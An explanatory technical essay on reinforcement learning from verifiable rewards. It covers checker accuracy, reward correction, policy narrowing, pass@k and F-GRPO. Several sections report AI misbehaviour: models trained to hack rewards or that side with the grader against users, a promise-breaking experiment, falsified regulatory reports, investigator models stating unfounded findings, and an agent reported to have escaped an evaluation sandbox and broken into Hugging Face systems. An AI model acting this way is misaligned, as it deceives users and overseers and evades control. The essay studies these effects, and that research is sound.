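Testing a checker on answers known to be right also matters, particularly when those answers are in unusual formats. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were equivalent to the correct one. Adding stricter tests can cause more right answers to be rejected. When language models wrote tests to repair weak ones, 61.9% of the new tests were faulty and rejected the reference solution.

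Some tasks need training cases in which the right result is to find nothing. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first tried two rewards, one of them a binary reward on models with a planted behaviour. Under these rewards, the investigator learned to produce alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and added models with nothing to find. These harmless cases made up half of the training in the best version and were necessary to keep false alarms rare.

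The developer should repeat these tests on the model's latest answers as training continues. The share of wrong answers that one checker without an answer key rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models producing the answers became stronger. That comparison used separate models rather than one model during training, but it shows how quickly an early estimate of f can go out of date.

If f and n are known, the developer can also correct the reward:

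corrected reward = (R − f) / (1 − f − n)

The corrected reward averages 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones. With GRPO, the developer has to apply the correction after the group calculation, because that calculation would otherwise cancel it. In the survey, corrections of this general kind improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 points over an ordinary rule-based reward. They assume that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, which is false in reward hacking. Nobody had tested them against errors that a model can exploit.

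### What habits training on rewards leaves behind

A model that has learned one shortcut may know only that shortcut, or it may have learned something more general, such as how to work out what the grader will reward. The difference matters more as agents become able to act outside their test environments. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent operated by OpenAI left a supposedly isolated cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

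Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They also applied the method of the promise-breaking test to harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where the grader preferred one option and users preferred the other.

They applied the method to models from four stages of o3's reinforcement learning and averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations. Models from later stages sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so later models had not simply become more responsive to anything they read in the documents.

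Models that other researchers had trained to hack rewards were also more sensitive to the grader than the original models. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

In the promise-breaking experiment, the late version of o3 broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task as it had before reading any documents. The large difference between the two copies arose because the other copy became much more honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty. The model's honesty therefore depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader, but the experiment did not show that those beliefs had made an honest model dishonest.

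The evidence for a trend comes from a single training run without safety training. Most of the tests involved coding. However, the late version was also much more sensitive to the grader than the early version in a test of whether it would falsify regulatory reports. The increase was small and uncertain on two of the four main coding evaluations. The researchers also could not rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured the grader.

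*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. The study was a project for a training course, and one negative result on another model does not refute the finding for o3. But it is a reason not to assume that every model trained on verifiable rewards becomes a reward-seeker.

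The models may differ because of how varied their training was. The blog post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 attempts. With one environment, a skill that is useful only there gets 10,000 attempts of practice. With the attempts split evenly across 100 environments, each such skill gets 100, but a habit that helps everywhere still gets 10,000. If working out what the grader rewards raises the success rate in most environments, training in many environments gives that habit an advantage over skills that help in only one.

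In the post's simplified mathematical model, the rarer the habit is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before the habit takes over. This result depends on the assumption that reasoning about the reward improves performance on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. Real training may not meet these conditions. For example, if the checkers are accurate and the tasks state their requirements clearly, thinking about the grader may bring no extra reward.

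Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026). They want to use such measurements to test arguments of this kind, and they checked the framework on actual training runs. Even if the framework correctly describes how traits spread, showing that the most advanced models are becoming reward-seekers would require measuring those models. The measurements would also have to distinguish reward-seeking from motives that look like it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that several such motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

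Variety favours good habits as well as bad ones. The same calculation applies to checking one's arithmetic or reading the instructions twice, and accurate checkers make it more likely that habits like these, rather than bad ones, earn the reward.

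## Checking whether training on wins has narrowed the policy

Even a perfect checker gives the same reward to a policy that always gives one right answer and to a policy that varies among many. If the task is to name a prime number below 10, a policy that always outputs 7 succeeds 100% of the time, and so does one that outputs 2, 3, 5 and 7 equally often.

Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that when a task has at least two right answers, infinitely many policies earn the maximum reward of 1. The reward therefore does not steer REINFORCE toward a varied policy over a repetitive one.

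### What the penalty for drifting does

Many training runs subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let a(y) be the starting model's probability of giving the answer y, and π(y) the trained policy's. The quantity to maximise is then

J = p − β · KL(π ‖ a), where KL(π ‖ a) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / a(y))

The *KL divergence* is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model rarely gives. The designer chooses the weight β.

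With this penalty, the single best policy multiplies the starting probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the starting model is right half the time, β = 0.5 gives a success rate of 88%, and β = 0.1 gives more than 99.99%. The relative probabilities of the correct answers don't change. As β approaches zero, the best policy therefore approaches the starting model restricted to its correct answers, which Dymetman calls the *filtered model*. Sampling from the starting model and discarding every wrong answer would give the same distribution.

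Dymetman illustrates the difficulty with five possible answers, of which the first three are correct. The starting model gives the five answers with probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%. The last two columns list the values that the formula for J gives for four policies.

| Policy | Probabilities of the five answers (%) | Success rate | KL | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
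| Filtered model | 20, 44, 36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Always the first answer | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.977 |
| Close to the filtered model | 18.6, 40.9, 33.5, 2.8, 4.2 | 93% | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Mostly the third answer | 5, 5, 88, 1, 1 | 98% | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.968 |

The filtered model scores highest at both values of β. If the network cannot represent it, and only the third and fourth policies are available, the better choice depends on β. The third policy is closer to the filtered model, since matching it would mean moving 7% of the probability, compared with 54% for the fourth. At β = 0.1 the third policy also scores higher. Once β falls below about 0.064, its smaller KL divergence no longer makes up for its success rate being five points lower, and the fourth policy scores higher despite putting 0.88 of its probability on a single answer.

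A language model may well be unable to represent the filtered model. It writes one token at a time, so to give every correct answer its proper share of probability, it must coordinate its choices at every point where those answers diverge. Repeating one answer only requires memorising one sequence of tokens.

Dymetman tested this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as correct if the first and last symbols match. The policy chose each symbol based only on the one before it, so its choice of the last symbol could not depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone, although nine sequences are correct.

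The same limited policy could have stayed much closer to the filtered model, but it would have been less accurate. The version that best covered the correct sequences, by one standard measure, was right only 39% of the time. Dymetman predicts that this extends to real language models but does not prove it. Limited capacity is not the only cause of collapse, because a policy that could represent the filtered model still collapsed when training began with a very small β. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, which is a reason to lower β in stages.

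### How pass@1 can rise while pass@64 falls

The usual test for narrowing is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 20% to 90% but lowers it on another from 5% to 0.1%. The table shows pass@k averaged over the two problems.

| Attempts k | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
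|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 50.2% |
| 8 | 58.4% | 50.4% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 53.1% |

Training made the model far better for someone who takes its first answer, but cut its value by almost half for someone who can check 64 answers and keep a correct one.

Testers usually make n attempts, count the c successes and estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one success in 64 attempts, the estimate of pass@8 is 12.5%. When k equals n, the estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1, so a single lucky attempt counts as a solved problem. A developer can measure how much this matters by sampling the same model twice and counting the problems that appear gained or lost.

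Pass@k does not measure variety among correct answers. The policy that always answers 7 has a pass@64 of 100%. The score falls only when a model starts to repeat a wrong answer on problems that it used to solve occasionally. Dymetman's argument therefore explains a loss of variety better than it explains a fall in pass@k. A developer who cares about variety has to count the different correct answers separately.

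### Does training on wins create new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that such training sharpens existing abilities and adds no new ones. They compared a range of models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, one 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts kept falling. DeepSeek's researchers had reported a similar pattern in 2024, but only for one model on two mathematics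 benchmarks.

The starting model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests that it could have produced them itself. That test covered only two problems. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions stayed ahead of its starting model at every k.

"Adds none" has to refer to a realistic number of attempts, because a language model gives every possible text some probability and would solve every problem if its attempts were unlimited. By that standard, AlphaZero's random starting network could already play perfect chess. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256. If training raises its success rate to 50%, whether that counts as sharpening or as a new ability depends on how low a success rate still counts as being able to solve the problem.

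Lucky guesses complicate the comparison. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time. With 1,024 random guesses, the chance that at least one is right is 64%. If training reduces such guessing, as Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue, part of the fall in pass@k comes from fewer lucky guesses, which is an improvement.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning on problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it had at least one for five of the six problems they could judge. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Lucky guesses probably do not explain the whole effect, though six problems are too few to show how much of it guessing explains on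 AIME.

The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that combine simpler steps. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026) describes a small network that first learned individual rules for rewriting symbols. The researchers knew everything in its training data and could check every step it wrote, so they could easily detect lucky guesses. After further training based only on whether its final answer was right, the network solved new problems that it had rarely solved before this training, even with far more attempts. *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))* also concludes that language models can learn new skills this way, by combining ones they already have. Prakash and Buvanesh's results on star puzzles fit this account, since practice on easier puzzles taught their model to solve hard ones.

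Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, propose that the kind of task explains the disagreement. They used a win-loss reward on 200 questions to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to use a search tool. Some questions need a chain of searches. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find out who directed the film. The table shows how many questions each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, out of 100 test questions of each kind.

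| Questions | Starting model | After win-loss training | After imitating expert searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| A chain of searches | 77 | 81 | 73 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds abilities when a task requires a chain of searches, but their results support only a weaker conclusion. On questions that required a chain, the trained model gained five and lost one. If each change were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time. The split was the same on questions that required independent searches. Combining the two kinds of question lowers the figure to about 4%, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but there is no evidence that chains of searches benefited more. The mathematics result does not test Yue and colleagues' claim, because the training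 included no mathematics.

Training length does not fully explain why the studies disagree. Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall during training, whereas *ProRL* (2025) reports that prolonged training uncovered strategies that the starting model did not produce even when sampled extensively. NVIDIA, whose researchers developed ProRL, says that adding training steps eventually stopped helping, and it turned to more attempts at each problem during training. Yue and colleagues had found that raising that number from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but not enough to match the starting model.

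Some reported gains also depend on outside help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over five starting models. In each of three rounds, they found which problems the current model could solve in 256 attempts and trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond that limit. Then they ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Ordinary training on wins lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points. The 9.8-point gain shows that a model can get past its earlier limit, but the teacher's solutions contained information that wins and losses don't provide.

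Other groups have reproduced the fall in pass@k that Yue and colleagues measured, but the controlled experiments count against a general rule that training on wins adds nothing. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and left open whether training at a larger scale would change it. Their largest models had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger models or much longer training runs.

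### Keeping the rare correct answers

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, trace part of the narrowing to the size of the group. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem succeed, but only 5% use a particular unusual solution. If a group contains both wins and losses but not that solution, the update reinforces the other correct answers, and the unusual one tends to lose probability to them. With success rate p, a share τ for the unusual solution and N attempts, the chance of such an update is

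(1 − τ)^N − (p − τ)^N − (1 − p)^N

In this example, the chance that a group of attempts changes the model without including the unusual solution is 45% for two attempts, 66% for eight (a common group size), 19% for 32 and 0.1% for 128. Very small groups change the model less often because they often contain only wins or only losses, and large groups usually include the unusual solution.

The proposed remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of attempts that succeeded. With γ = 0.5, a group with seven wins out of eight keeps 35% of its usual weight, and a group with one win keeps 94%. This favours problems on which success is rare, but does not single out rare answers within a group. For large groups, the same γ changes GRPO's weight on ∇p from 1/√(p(1 − p)) to 1/√p, which lies between the weights for maximising p and log p.

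Plyusov and colleagues compared the following versions on six mathematics benchmarks, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Training | Attempts per problem | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with a lower learning rate | 8 | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| GRPO with a penalty for drifting | 8 | 37.2% | 72.0% |
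| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

F-GRPO with eight attempts matched the pass@256 of GRPO with 32. But lowering the learning rate to shrink the updates by the same average amount recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points that F-GRPO gained, so most of the benefit at k = 256 may come from changing the model less. F-GRPO's advantage over a lower learning rate is clearer at pass@1. On tests outside mathematics, F-GRPO raised pass@256 from 55.9% to 63.3%, still well below the starting model's 70.7%.

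The penalty for drifting raised pass@256 by about eight points here, but Yue and colleagues found that it made pass@128 much worse. Their penalty had a fixed weight of 0.001, while Plyusov and colleagues tuned the weight. A developer should therefore measure the penalty's effect before relying on it.

In a maze experiment where each maze had only one correct path, pass@k still fell during training with ordinary GRPO. Because there were no alternative solutions to lose, the model must have lost the ability to solve some mazes. F-GRPO improved both pass@1 and pass@256 in this experiment.

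A more direct approach is to train on pass@k itself. Its gradient is

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k − 1) · ∇p

For k = 8, the weight on ∇p is about 7.5 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time but only 0.06 for one it solves half the time. Training on pass@8 alone therefore does little to make moderately reliable answers more reliable. If the model makes its attempts in sequence and is told after each failure, it is harder to assign credit to individual attempts. *Learning to Correct* (2026) shows that weighting each attempt by whether it passed gives a biased gradient, and proposes a correction.

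In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) have the model write three different answers in one response and reward it for each correct one. When a question has a single right answer, this is the same as training on pass@3. They tested that case on HotPotQA questions with missing evidence. A model trained to give one answer, but asked for three, included the right one 23% of the time. Training on sets of three raised this to 27% and raised the accuracy of the first answer from 17% to 19%.

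The gain was larger on short programming tasks, where the model trained with the new reward produced 42% more correct programs than the single-answer model given the same prompt. The researchers counted programs as different if their syntax differed, which overstates the variety. In one of their examples, two of the three "different" programs compare the lengths of the same two strings, and the only difference is that one stores the strings first.

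On medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, the model found 18% more correct diagnoses. But its first diagnosis was right only 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained and asked to give just one. A developer who needs a single best diagnosis would do better with the ordinary reward.

Dymetman favours replacing the KL divergence with a measure that penalises the policy π for missing correct answers. One option is to reverse the arguments to get KL(f ‖ π), where f is the filtered model. It is large when π gives almost no probability to an answer that f gives often. Dymetman cites two studies, from 2025 and 2026, in which measures of this kind preserved more variety.

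The simplest way to minimise the reversed divergence is to collect the starting model's correct answers and imitate them. In the symbol-rewriting experiment, imitating a model's successes improved results early on, but the gains then levelled off, while reinforcement learning continued to improve results. Staying close to the starting model's correct answers can preserve variety, but it may not teach the model to find answers that it almost never produces.

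### When narrowing does no harm

Narrowing to one correct answer does no harm if the user needs only one. In the counter game, the best policy always opens by taking two, and varying that move would lose games. A fall in pass@256 may also be harmless in a product that generates only one answer for each user.

Narrowing matters when a system can make many attempts and keep one that works, for example by using a proof checker to find the one valid proof among 256. It also matters when the user wants alternatives, as a doctor does when symptoms fit several illnesses, and when an opponent can exploit predictable choices, as in rock-paper-scissors.

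Narrowing also matters to developers who plan further training, even if users never see more than one answer. If a model's success rate on a hard problem falls from 5% to 0.1%, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains a win falls from 34% to 0.8%. The model then has almost no wins to learn from on that problem in later training.
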